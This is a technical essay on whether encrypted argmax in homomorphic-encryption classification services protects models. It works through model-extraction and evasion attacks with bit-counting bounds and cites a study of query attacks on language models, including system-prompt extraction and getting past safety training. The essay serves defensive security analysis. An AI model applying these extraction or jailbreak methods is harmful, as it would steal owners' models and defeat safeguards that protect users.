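# Encrypted argmax in private classification services: what hiding the scores protects and what it costs

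## Private classification and what the client gets to see

A private classification service runs a machine-learning model on data that the service's operator cannot read. The client encrypts an input and sends it, the server computes on the encrypted data, and only the client can decrypt the result. Encrypted argmax is an extra step at the end of the server's computation that reduces the model's numerical scores to a single label before decryption, so the client learns which class scored highest but not by how much. Hiding the scores matters because a client who chooses each query based on earlier answers can use them to copy the model or steer its predictions, often with few queries. Whether the step is worthwhile depends on how much a client can still learn from labels alone, and on how much work it takes to find the largest of several encrypted numbers.

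A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of C classes. Mann, Weinert and colleagues use the common example of handwritten digits in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*. The classifier takes a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels as 784 numbers and outputs ten scores, one per digit. The raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order. Argmax returns the position of the largest score, which is the predicted label.

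Encryption is needed when the input and the model have different owners. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) describes a hospital that holds patients' biomarkers and a diagnostic laboratory that holds a proprietary risk model. The hospital is not allowed to upload its records, and the laboratory is unwilling to hand over its model. Private inference, also known as secure inference, is any method that gives the hospital its answer while hiding the records from the laboratory and the model from the hospital.

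### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a party compute on encrypted values without holding the key. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos raised the idea in the late 1970s, and in 2009 Craig Gentry found the first scheme that supports both addition and multiplication, which together suffice for any arithmetic circuit. In today's schemes, each ciphertext contains a small random term, called noise, that security depends on. Every operation increases the noise, and if it grows too large, the ciphertext no longer decrypts correctly. Gentry's solution was bootstrapping, in which the server runs the decryption procedure under encryption to produce a fresh ciphertext of the same value. Bootstrapping can be repeated without limit, but it is slow, so when the circuit's depth is known, designers often avoid it by choosing large enough parameters.

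Most work on sizeable encrypted neural networks uses CKKS (named after its four inventors), a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. It stores a number by multiplying it by a large scaling factor and rounding. With a factor of 1,000 (real ones are nearer 2^50), 1.5 becomes 1,500 and 2.0 becomes 2,000. Their sum, 3,500, still includes the factor once and represents 3.5. Their product, 3,000,000, includes it twice, so the server has to divide by 1,000 to get 3,000, which represents 3.0. Each such division uses up one link, called a level, in a chain of moduli whose length the user fixes at the start, as Narasimhan explains. Additions use up no levels. A ciphertext with d levels can therefore go through d multiplications in a row before the server must bootstrap or stop.

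A CKKS ciphertext also holds a vector of numbers in separate slots, and one operation acts on every slot at once, which makes large linear layers practical. The server can add, multiply and rotate the slots, but it cannot read a value and branch on it. Because the scheme has no comparison operation, even finding the largest of ten numbers requires many successive levels of additions and multiplications.

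TFHE, by contrast, works on bits or small integers and refreshes the ciphertext after every gate, so depth is effectively unlimited. The same refresh can apply a lookup table to the encrypted value, which makes comparisons straightforward. But TFHE has no counterpart to CKKS's slots, and *FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025) observes that neural networks under TFHE have therefore stayed small, with a few layers at most. The paper's own framework uses CKKS. On a consumer processor, it takes 13 seconds to classify a handwritten digit and 403 seconds to classify a thumbnail photograph with the deeper ResNet-20 network. An encrypted argmax adds to these times.

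Homomorphic services of this kind are non-interactive. The client sends one message, receives one back, and can be offline in between. In two-party protocols, the client and server instead exchange messages throughout. Two common techniques are secret sharing and garbled circuits. Secret sharing splits a number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and each party holds one part. With garbled circuits, one party encrypts a Boolean circuit gate by gate and the other evaluates it. Boolean circuits can compute comparisons directly, and protocols such as CrypTFlow2 offer argmax as an ordinary layer. Mann and colleagues list the drawbacks of interaction: it requires a round of communication after every layer, the client must stay involved to the end, and the client learns the number and types of layers, which a non-interactive server can keep hidden. The choice between the two approaches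 affects how much computation and communication argmax needs, but not what the client can learn from the label.

### What a security proof covers

The standard guarantee for private inference is that neither side learns more than the agreed output. Cryptographers prove it by constructing a simulator, a program that receives only what a party is entitled to know and uses it to produce a fake record of the protocol's messages. If no efficient test can distinguish the fake record from a real one, an attacker can't work out anything from the real messages that they couldn't have worked out from what they were entitled to know.

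The entitlement includes the answers. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, are explicit about this in the proof for their system, in which several organisations jointly fine-tune a classifier that stays encrypted even on the server. Their simulator receives some public facts, the attackers' own data, and every label that the attackers obtained by querying. A definition that withheld the labels, they point out, would be unachievable for any system that answers queries. In a second theorem they let a coalition of clients try to guess which of two datasets an honest client holds, and they bound the coalition's advantage over a coin toss by

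negl(λ) + δ(Q_tot).

The first term covers what the encryption hides, and it shrinks towards zero as the security parameter λ grows. The second term, δ, is what an attacker can learn from Q_tot label queries, chosen freely and adaptively. If decryption requires t clients and each client is allowed Q answers, a coalition of t − 1 clients has Q_tot = (t − 1)Q. δ depends only on the content and number of the answers, so longer keys do not change it. The theorem does not determine its size.

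This gap has been known for years. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), secure inference relies on the assumption that a network's outputs do not reveal its weights, and "This assumption is false". The paper lists label-only output among several promising defences, any of which would have broken its attack. Mann and colleagues call the leak intrinsic to selling predictions as a service, suggest limiting either the number of queries or the information in each answer, and add that most research on secure inference does not address the problem. Some designs do not try to prevent extraction. *Dash* (2023), a system built on garbled circuits, leaves model privacy out of its security goals on the grounds that extraction attacks make it impossible in many scenarios. The threat model of *Gecko* (2026) treats the returned class probabilities as an intended disclosure,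 so a client who uses them to train a copy does not commit a breach.

That is consistent with the usual assumption that the parties are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the protocol and try to learn what they can from what they see. A client can still follow the protocol while encrypting a carefully chosen sequence of strange but valid inputs. With a linear scoring model, a handful of such inputs is enough to recover every coefficient.

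A client who breaks the protocol can also defeat label-only output by sending a ciphertext that no honest client would produce. Kanpak and colleagues note that their encrypted comparisons work only for scores within a certain range. A malformed query can push the scores outside that range, and the server then returns a polynomial in the scores instead of a label. Zero-knowledge proofs could prevent this by showing that each query is well formed without revealing it, but their system does not include them. Security proofs against malicious clients are rarer than those against honest-but-curious ones. MUSE is designed for a malicious client and an honest-but-curious server, because clients are more numerous than service providers, less regulated and less well protected.

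The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes three goals a curious client might have: model extraction, evasion and membership inference. Model extraction means learning the model's architecture or parameters from its answers. The parameters need not match exactly, since different parameters can compute the same function, and a copy that behaves the same way is as good for most purposes. Evasion means altering an input slightly so that the model gives it a wrong label, or a specific label the attacker has chosen. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can matter a great deal if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Achieving one goal often helps with another. For example, an attacker who has a copy of the model can use it to prepare evasive inputs without further queries.

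NIST also separates score-based evasion, where the attacker sees confidence values or logits, from decision-based evasion, where the attacker sees only the label. Cryptanalysts call the latter the hard-label setting. It restricts the attacker more but offers limited protection, since NIST reports that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST calls an attack adaptive if it is designed with knowledge of the defence, whereas in an adaptive query attack, the kind that matters for a prediction service, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones.

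### Counting the bits in an answer

Simple counting limits how much information can pass through the answers. A label is one of C possibilities, so it carries at most log2 C bits, and Q labels carry at most Q log2 C. Adaptive querying does not lift this limit. Once an attacker has settled on a strategy, the first query is fixed, the second depends only on the first answer, the third on the first two, and so on. The sequence of answers therefore determines the entire conversation, and only C^Q such sequences exist. A vector of scores, by contrast, consists of C numbers, and at p bits of precision each it can carry up to C × p bits. With p = 16:

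| Classes | Label, at most | Score vector, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 32 bits | 32 |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 160 bits | 48 |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 1,600 bits | 241 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 16,000 bits | 1,605 |

Suppose a ten-class model has 7,680 parameters, and a client with no prior idea of their values wants to learn each one to 16 bits, or 122,880 bits in total. The client would need at least 768 answers if the service returned score vectors. If the service used encrypted argmax and returned only labels, the client would need at least 36,991, about 48 times as many.

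But the counting bound is only a minimum, and an attack that comes close to it may not always exist. One does exist in a well-studied case. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) considers an interface that returns only a language model's top-scoring token but lets the user add a bias to chosen tokens' scores. A token is a word or piece of a word, so this is a label with a very large C. The obvious attack takes one token at a time and uses binary search to find the bias at which it overtakes the top-scoring token. If the scores span a range of 100 and the attacker wants them to within 1/64, this takes about 13 queries per score. A better attack biases up to 300 tokens at once, so any of them might win and each answer can carry up to log2 300, or 8.2 bits. The counting bound is then 1.53 to 3.57 queries per score for precisions between 6 and 23 bits, and the best attack needed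 only about one more query per score than that.

An ordinary classifier offers no bias control, and the minimum in that calculation assumes scores spread evenly over their range, so the closeness may not carry over. Still, it shows why the counting bound doesn't prove difficulty. An eavesdropper with a ciphertext and the public key often has enough information to determine the secret, but computing it would take longer than the age of the universe. Labels have no such computational protection, so once the client has enough of them, the remaining calculation may be easy. Kanpak and colleagues therefore state the protection from label-only output as a bound on queries and don't claim hardness.

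Hardly any attacker wants every bit of the model, though that was another assumption in the worked example. Making a copy that agrees with the original on 95% of inputs takes far less than 16 bits per parameter, and even less if the attacker already has similar training data. An attacker who wants to evade the classifier needs only one input that works. Finding out whether a given patient was in the training set means learning a single bit.

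An attacker who chooses queries carelessly learns much less than log2 C bits per answer. If a two-class service returns the same label to 99 queries out of 100, the average answer carries 0.08 bits instead of 1. To get the full bit, the attacker has to query inputs near the boundary between the classes, where both labels are equally likely, and needs earlier answers to find that boundary. Adaptive querying therefore brings the attacker closer to the limit of log2 C bits per answer without raising it.

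### Adaptive and fixed attackers, measured

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to measure this effect. Their subjects were language models, not classifiers. They write Z for what the attacker observes in one answer, T for what the attacker wants to know, and I(Z;T) for the mutual information between the two, the average number of bits that one answer carries about the target. An attacker who tolerates an error rate of ε must, by their first theorem, send at least

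N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

queries, where for an adaptive attacker I is the leakage of the most revealing query available. Double the leakage and the required number of queries falls by half.

This formula is too strong to be a theorem. If one answer reveals a yes-or-no secret, it carries one bit and one query is enough, yet for an error rate of 1% the formula requires at least 6.6 queries. The paper's version for a secret with K possible values, N ≥ ((1 − ε) log2 K − 1) / I, is consistent with this example and closely related to the counting bound above. In any case, one can test the inverse relation between N and I by experiment.

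Kaneko and Baldwin tested whether the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the leakage. They used seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families, and three kinds of attack: extracting a hidden system prompt, getting past safety training, and recovering text that a model had been made to forget. The adaptive attackers used two established methods that revise each prompt according to the last response, while the fixed attackers paraphrased a set of starting prompts and ignored the responses. Both could make at most 2,000 queries. The attackers saw either the answer's text alone or the text with token scores, the model's written reasoning, or both. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leakage with a trained neural network and plotted it against the number of queries to success, both on logarithmic scales, where an exact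 inverse relation gives a line of slope −1.

For adaptive attackers, the average slopes lay between −0.97 and −1.03 across the seven models. For fixed attackers, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so extra leakage helped them little or not at all. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's text, about a hundred when they also saw scores, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning.

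The adaptive result is solid despite one small discrepancy. Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1, but their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. This is the smallest p-value from three tests on one of seven models, so chance explains it well enough. The flat slopes for the fixed attackers call for more caution, because those attackers never used the token scores and so could not have been sped up by them. The experiment confirms that leakage helps only an attacker who acts on it, but it is weaker evidence of how a cleverer fixed strategy would perform, such as sending a prepared list of queries and analysing all the scores afterwards.

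Later work also measures leakage in bits per query. *Spore* (2026), an attack that extracts private information from language models, obtained close to 1.5 bits per query from GPT-5.4. An answer made of many tokens can carry that much. A classifier behind an encrypted argmax can leak at most 3.32 bits per query if it has ten classes. How close an attacker can get to that limit depends on the model and the method of attack, and Kaneko and Baldwin's figures for language models do not establish it.

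## A linear scoring service copied from a handful of answers

With a linear model, a client who sees raw scores can reach the counting limit exactly, using a list of queries prepared in advance. Narasimhan demonstrates this with the hospital and the laboratory. The laboratory's risk score is a weighted sum of four biomarkers plus a constant, the bias:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b.

The laboratory computes this sum under CKKS. To copy the model, the hospital first sends four zeros. Every weighted term is then zero, so the answer is b. It then sends (1, 0, 0, 0), receives w₁ + b, and subtracts b. Three more queries of this kind give the other weights. In Narasimhan's run, the five answers gave every coefficient to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³, which is the precision of CKKS. The encryption did not prevent this, because the hospital used only numbers it had a right to decrypt.

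### Why d + 1 answers are enough

A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and the bias. A query x with answer s gives one linear equation, b + w·x = s. The client therefore needs d + 1 equations, which have a single solution if the extended query vectors (1, x) are linearly independent. With d or fewer answers, some non-zero vector is orthogonal to every extended query, and adding it to the true parameters changes none of the answers, so the client can't determine the parameters. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, formally state the attack with d + 1 queries, which always recovers the parameters exactly.

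Zeros and unit vectors keep the arithmetic simple, but the records of five real patients would also work, provided their extended vectors are linearly independent. The hospital can therefore copy the model without sending any odd-looking inputs, and it can send all five queries in one batch. A query limit would have to be four patients or fewer to prevent this. With C classes, each answer contains C scores and gives one equation for each class, so d + 1 answers still suffice.

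Returning a probability instead of a raw score doesn't prevent copying in the two-class case. Two-class logistic regression passes the score through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The client can recover the score with s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each query again gives a linear equation. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic regression models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested, and each would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. The number of queries needed depends only on the number of features, not on how many records the model was trained on.

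Narasimhan lists non-linear scoring, such as a sigmoid, among the defences a laboratory could add, but concedes that it only makes extraction harder. For a sigmoid, even that overstates the protection, because the client can invert the sigmoid and still needs only d + 1 answers. The client loses some precision when p is close to 0 or 1, where a tiny error in p becomes a large error in s, but it can avoid this by choosing inputs with moderate scores.

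Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025), in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, try to protect the linear layer. In their design, the client runs a public language model, and the server keeps only the small matrices that fine-tuning added. They warn that a client could easily compute those matrices from the answers. To prevent this, they transform the layer to make extracting its weights as hard as Learning with Errors, the cryptographic problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. The d + 1 argument limits what any such transformation can achieve. If the answers remain an exact linear function of the input, the client can recover that function, whatever form the server stores it in. If the answers contain small errors, a client who can choose any inputs can still fit a close approximation by least squares. It is hard to see how a layer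 could keep its original function and avoid both cases.

### Probabilities over several classes

With more than two classes, a service usually turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, which divides each e^(sᵢ) by the sum of all of them. The sum is the same for every class, so it cancels when the client divides one probability by another:

ln(pᵢ / pₖ) = sᵢ − sₖ.

The client picks one class k as a reference and obtains C − 1 linear equations from each answer. After d + 1 answers, it knows how every class's row (its weights and bias) differs from the reference row. It can't learn the rows themselves, because adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But it can still build a working copy by setting the reference row to zero and using the differences as the other rows. The copy will return the original's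 probabilities on every input.

Tramèr and colleagues instead treated the multiclass case as a non-linear system and solved it numerically, which took more answers. For a softmax model with five classes and 105 features, they used 530 answers to get a perfect match and 265 to get a nearly perfect one. With log-ratios, 106 precise answers are enough. In their tests, rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did much better than an attack that used only labels.

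### Finding the boundary from labels

Encrypted argmax hides the scores, which are the right-hand sides of these equations. The client learns from a label only that one class scored at least as high as the others, which gives inequalities instead of equations. The client can still get equations by finding inputs at which two classes tie.

Suppose the service labels one input a and another b. The client queries the midpoint between them, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. Each label halves the interval, so finding the flip to within ε on a segment of length L takes log₂(L/ε) labels. That is about ten for a thousandth of the segment and twenty for a millionth. At the flip the two scores are equal:

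(w_a − w_b)·x + (b_a − b_b) = 0.

Each boundary point gives one such equation. Because the right-hand side is zero, multiplying all the unknowns by a constant gives another solution. The client knows which label is on each side of the boundary, which rules out negative constants, but the positive scale stays unknown.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gives a method for recovering a two-class linear model from its labels. Starting from a point on the boundary, the client nudges each feature in turn and sees from the label whether its weight is positive or negative. It then moves the point a distance t₁ along the first feature, off the boundary, and searches along feature i for the distance tᵢ that brings it back. The two moves must cancel, so t₁w₁ + tᵢwᵢ = 0, which gives the ratio of the two weights. Because the starting point lies on the boundary, the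 client can then work out the bias. This recovers every weight and the bias, all divided by |w₁|. The same routine is a building block for attacks on networks with hidden layers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) also shows how to extract such networks from labels.

If the laboratory answered only "high risk" or "low risk", the hospital would need four boundary points. Locating all four to within a thousandth of a unit interval would take about 40 labels, compared with five scores for the score attack. Matching the score attack's precision of 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ would take about 43 labels per point, or 172 in all, but the laboratory's comparison would not be exact enough for that. Kanpak and colleagues note that an encrypted comparison can distinguish two scores only if they differ by more than a fixed margin, so further labels are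 unreliable once the search gets closer than that.

The measured figures are higher than these because the models had more features, but they are still low. Tramèr and colleagues tried Lowd and Meek's 2005 boundary search on two-class linear models. It needed about 2,050 labels on average, roughly 50 times as many as the score attack. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used an algorithm that needs fewer labels, roughly 2d log(1/ε). At Amazon's prices, nine cents' worth of queries was enough to copy most of the two-class linear models they tried. The price rose to $3.65 when the service randomly falsified some of its labels.

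### Two features and three classes

With several classes, every pair of neighbouring classes has its own boundary. *Normal Alignment* (2026) recovers the difference between two classes' rows by small steps and binary search, much as in the two-class case, but only up to an unknown factor. A client who wants one consistent copy has to find out how these factors relate to each other. A small example shows how. Let the server's scores be

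- A: 2x₁ + x₂ + 1
- B: −x₁ + 3x₂
- C: −x₂ + 2

A client who sees scores sends (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives (1, 0, 2), (3, −1, 2) and (2, 3, 1). The first answer gives the three biases, and subtracting it from the other two gives the six weights. If the service returns probabilities instead, the answer to (0, 0) is 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The log-ratios of A and B to C are −1 and −2, which are their biases minus C's.

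A client who sees only labels searches along five lines:

| Line searched | Labels on either side | Flip found at (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | C and A | (0.5, 0) |
| x₂ = −1 | C and A | (1.5, −1) |
| x₁ = −1 | C and B | (−1, 0.25) |
| x₁ = −2 | C and B | (−2, 0) |
| x₁ = 1 | A and B | (1, 2) |

The first two points fix the line between C and A, so the client knows that A's score minus C's is α(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) for some positive α. The next two show that B's score minus C's is β(−0.25x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) for some positive β. So far α and β are unrelated. At the last point, A and B tie, so both expressions must have the same value there: 2.5α = 1.25β, and therefore β = 2α. The client sets α to 1 and C's row to zero, and gets this copy:

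- A: x₁ + x₂ − 0.5
- B: −0.5x₁ + 2x₂ − 1
- C: 0

The copy returns the same label as the original service on every input. At about ten labels per point, the client needed a little over 50 labels to build it, instead of three score answers.

The copy is less confident than the original, though, giving C a probability of 51% at (0, 0) instead of 67%. The true α is 2, but no number of labels would reveal that, because doubling every score never changes which one is largest. Returning only labels therefore hides the model's confidence, which has some value for a laboratory that sells calibrated risks. But α is a single number, and a hospital could estimate it from its own patients' outcomes.

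Recovering the model took five boundary points because its nine parameters, minus three for the common added vector and one for the scale, leave five unknowns. In general, there are (C − 1)(d + 1) − 1 unknowns. A class that never wins never appears in the labels, so its row stays unknown. If two classes share no boundary, the ratio between their scales may also stay unknown, but then it doesn't affect any label.

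A client can also train an ordinary classifier on the labels it has collected, instead of searching for boundaries. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) does this for the last layer of a network and notes that the fitted coefficients are not unique, so they may differ from the original's. The paper also warns against giving a row of zeros to a class that never appeared among the labels, because that class can win in the copy whenever all other scores are negative.

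### Counting bits for a larger classifier

A classifier with four classes and d = 768 features, a common size for the last layer on top of a language model, has 4 × 769 = 3,076 parameters. At 16 bits each, that is 49,216 bits. A score answer contains four 16-bit numbers, or 64 bits, so the client needs at least 769 answers to recover the parameters. The linear attack uses d + 1 = 769 answers, so it meets this bound exactly for raw scores. A label for one of four classes carries at most 2 bits, so the client would need at least 24,608 labels, 32 times as many.

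The figure for labels needs a correction, because labels can't reveal all 3,076 parameters however many the client collects. They can determine at most 3 × 769 − 1 = 2,306 numbers, which at 16 bits each require at least 18,448 labels. The boundary search takes 16 halvings to locate each of 2,306 points, or 36,896 labels. That is about twice the minimum, because a label in a search between two classes has two likely answers and so yields one bit instead of two.

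A rough copy needs far fewer bits. Suppose there are two classes and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around a point on the boundary. If the copy's boundary is tilted by an angle θ, the two models disagree only on the inputs between the two boundaries, which are a share θ/π of the total. A copy that agrees with the original on 90% of inputs can therefore be off by 18 degrees. Specifying the boundary's direction to within θ takes about log₂(1/sin θ) bits per coefficient, which is 1.7 bits for 90% agreement, 5 for 99% and 8.3 for 99.9%. Copies often do better on real inputs than on evenly spread ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that their multiclass copies made fewer errors on test data than on random inputs, apparently because the test data lay further from the boundaries.

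A client who needs only a rough copy may prefer not to search for exact boundary points. Tramèr and colleagues also tried training a copy on some labels, querying the inputs it was least certain about, and retraining. On two-class models, this reached 99% agreement with 827 labels on average, well under half of what the full boundary search needed. With more classes, 100 labels per parameter, or 26,000 on average, gave agreement above 99.9%. For a classifier of the size counted above, Kanpak and colleagues needed about 12,000 labels to reach 90%, even with randomly chosen queries. Random queries become wasteful as the target rises, because fewer of them fall where the copy is still wrong. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the share of inputs on which the copy may err. For a client who searches near the boundary, it grows only with log(1/ε).

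## PI-Attack and RobPI: steering predictions with returned scores, and noise as the cheaper defence

A client can make a classifier give a wrong answer without having a copy of it. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) gives the example of a face-recognition service that works on encrypted photographs and grants access to anyone it labels "admin". An outsider starts with an ordinary photograph and looks for a small change that makes the service return that label. The paper's PI-Attack (PI stands for private inference) uses the scores the service returns to find such changes. It works only if the service returns the output of the network's last linear layer, so it doesn't apply where an encrypted argmax follows that layer. The paper calls the attacking client malicious, although the client never breaks the protocol.

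### How PI-Attack uses the scores

PI-Attack changes an image's frequencies instead of its individual pixels. The discrete cosine transform represents an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, with 1,024 patterns for each colour channel of a 32 × 32 image. Low-frequency patterns represent broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency ones represent fine detail.

The client sends the original image and notes the score of its true class. It then adds a small multiple of the lowest-frequency pattern and sends the result. If the true class's score has fallen, the client keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the pattern, and if that doesn't lower the score either, it drops the pattern. It moves on to the next-lowest frequency and continues until another class has the highest score. A client who wants a particular wrong label keeps the changes that favour that label.

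Each pattern takes one or two queries, so the order matters. Xue and colleagues start with low frequencies because changes that fool a network are much more common there. In the stronger version of the attack, the step size also falls from 1.5 times a base size towards 0.5 times.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and on retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic retinopathy. The networks were small, with three convolutional blocks, and used squaring as their activation function because homomorphic encryption can compute a square directly. The comparison attacks were SimBA-DCT, which tries the same kind of wave patterns in random order, and Square Attack, which changes random square patches of pixels. The stated limits were 300 queries per image when the aim was a chosen wrong class and 100 when it was any wrong class. On the retinal images,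 the averages were about 100 and 50 queries.

The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded, with the average size of the change in brackets. The size is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, any wrong class | CIFAR-10, chosen class | Retinopathy, any wrong class | Retinopathy, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 85.64% (4.21) | 71.56% (5.44) | 64.32% (1.47) | 64.14% (1.18) |
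| SimBA-DCT | 78.28% (2.86) | 73.98% (4.81) | 73.28% (0.82) | 51.49% (0.92) |
| PI-Attack, fixed steps | 81.33% (2.79) | 81.48% (4.09) | 84.36% (0.84) | 63.28% (0.87) |
| PI-Attack, shrinking steps | 94.38% (3.61) | 94.22% (4.87) | 89.92% (1.15) | 76.48% (1.31) |

PI-Attack with shrinking steps has the highest success rate in every column, but it also makes larger changes than the fixed-step version. A norm of 4.87 is large for a thumbnail. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each of the picture's 3,072 values typically changes by about 9% of the brightness range. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) caps the norm at 1.0 for CIFAR-10. Under that cap, Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 87.76% of images and took 466 queries on average when it succeeded. PI-Attack's low query counts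 are therefore partly due to the size of its changes.

The paper's abstract claims 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier attacks, but the table of results doesn't support this. For attacks aimed at a chosen class on CIFAR-10, the average falls from about 302 queries to 201.5, a factor of 1.5. In the other three settings, all the attacks used almost the same number of queries. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data*, reported the same attack results and claimed a factor of at least 2.5. Both papers also plot success against queries, and the gap may be wider at some fixed success rate, but neither explains which comparison gives its factor.

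With a limit of 100 queries and a success rate of 94%, PI-Attack averaged 99.8 queries per image. If the attack had stopped as soon as the label changed, the average should have been well below the limit, so the column seems to record the queries allowed, not the queries needed. The success rates are better evidence that a client can use scores from a private service to steer it to a wrong label within one or two hundred queries.

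### What the client loses when it sees only labels

Encrypted argmax removes this guidance. In the three-class example above, the input (0, 0) gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and 2, so the label is C. If the client raises x₁ by 0.1, A's score rises to 1.2 and its gap to C shrinks from 1 to 0.8. A client who sees the scores can tell from this one step that the direction is right and that a step of 0.5 will close the gap. With only labels, the client gets C for every step up to 0.5. PI-Attack would then drop every pattern that didn't flip the label by itself, and would never build up a change from small steps.

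Attackers who see only labels therefore start from the other side of the boundary. According to *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, a score-based attack starts from the original image and tries to push it across the boundary without changing it by more than a fixed amount. A decision-based attack starts from an image that the service already misclassifies, often a heavily distorted one, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

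Boundary Attack, from 2018, does this with random steps, keeping those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label. HopSkipJump, from 2020, estimates a direction for each step. It finds a point on the boundary by binary search, submits many slightly altered copies of that point, and checks which get the wrong label. The average of the alterations that produced the wrong label, minus the average of the others, points roughly at right angles to the boundary. The attack steps in that direction and then searches back towards the original image.

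Other methods use the distance to the boundary in place of the score. In each direction from the original image, the label flips at some distance, and nearby directions usually have similar distances. The client can therefore search for the direction with the shortest distance much as PI-Attack searches for a lower score. Measuring one distance by binary search takes about ten labels, but checking whether a new direction is better takes only one. The client tests the image at the current best distance in the new direction, and if its label is wrong, the boundary is at least as close. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) speeds up this search with gradients from a surrogate, which is the attacker's own model for the same task. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the best label-only attack and the best score-based attack both used surrogates.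 A copy of the service made from its labels could be used as the surrogate.

Scores remain useful to an attacker even at the decision boundary. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines boundary search with scores. It sends altered copies of a boundary point and weights each alteration by how far it moved the gap between the scores. An attacker who sees only labels can count each alteration only as a plus or a minus.

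Returning only labels also makes it harder to target a particular class, because the attacker usually needs a starting image that already has the target label. In the targeted tests of *GuidedRay* (2026), five of the six label-only attacks received such an image. For the face-recognition service, that would be a photograph the service already accepts as the administrator. With scores, the outsider can start from any photograph and gradually change it to raise the administrator's score.

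### How many more queries labels require

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, estimate that strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries and decision-based (label-only) attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) puts label-only attacks at up to tens of thousands. Measured averages for score-based attacks are usually in the low hundreds. Dashtbani and colleagues found that Square Attack needed an average of 115 queries against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and always succeeded, when each pixel value could change by 5% of its range. With a tighter limit of about 3%, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports an average of 147 queries for Square Attack (median 67) and 107 for its own method (median 50).

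Zheng and colleagues ran score-based and label-only attacks against the same ResNet-50, and counted an untargeted label-only attack as a failure after 10,000 queries. On some images, every label-only method failed or needed many of those queries, mostly because the images lay far from any decision boundary. When the limit was on the largest change to any single pixel value, random search needed clearly fewer queries than attacks that estimate gradients. NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for recent black-box methods is therefore possible for a good method on an easy image, but it is not a safe estimate for all label-only attacks.

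The number of queries a score-based attack needs also depends on how much it may change the image. Reza and colleagues found that, with an ℓ2 limit of 2 on full-size photographs, Square Attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 50.7% of images within 1,000 queries and needed 20,000 to reach 93.6%. Comparing an attack that takes dozens of queries with one that takes thousands therefore means little unless both have the same limit.

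A label-only attacker would be able to do very little within PI-Attack's query limits. In the settings that *Contract And Conquer* (2026) lists for HopSkipJump, each gradient estimate takes 100 labels, which is PI-Attack's entire query limit for an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10.

Extra queries also take a long time when each one runs on encrypted data. At the 403 seconds that FHEON takes per thumbnail, 115 queries in a row would take about 13 hours, and 2,000 would take more than nine days. The attacker can shorten this by running independent queries in parallel, such as those for the altered copies in HopSkipJump. But a private service also loses one defence against such attacks. The operator of an ordinary service can look for clients who send many nearly identical images, which the operator of a private service can't do because they can count the images but not see them.

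### Noise on the scores

RobPI, the defence Xue and colleagues propose, still returns scores but adds a fresh random number to each one before the client decrypts them. The server draws these numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This takes one addition per answer and uses no levels, whereas encrypted argmax, which Phoenix and its successor build from polynomial approximations of comparisons, needs a long chain of multiplications.

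The noise is meant to mislead the client about whether a change helped. Suppose a change to the image moves the true class's score by A. The client sees the difference between two noisy scores, which is

A + σ(Δ₂ − Δ₁),

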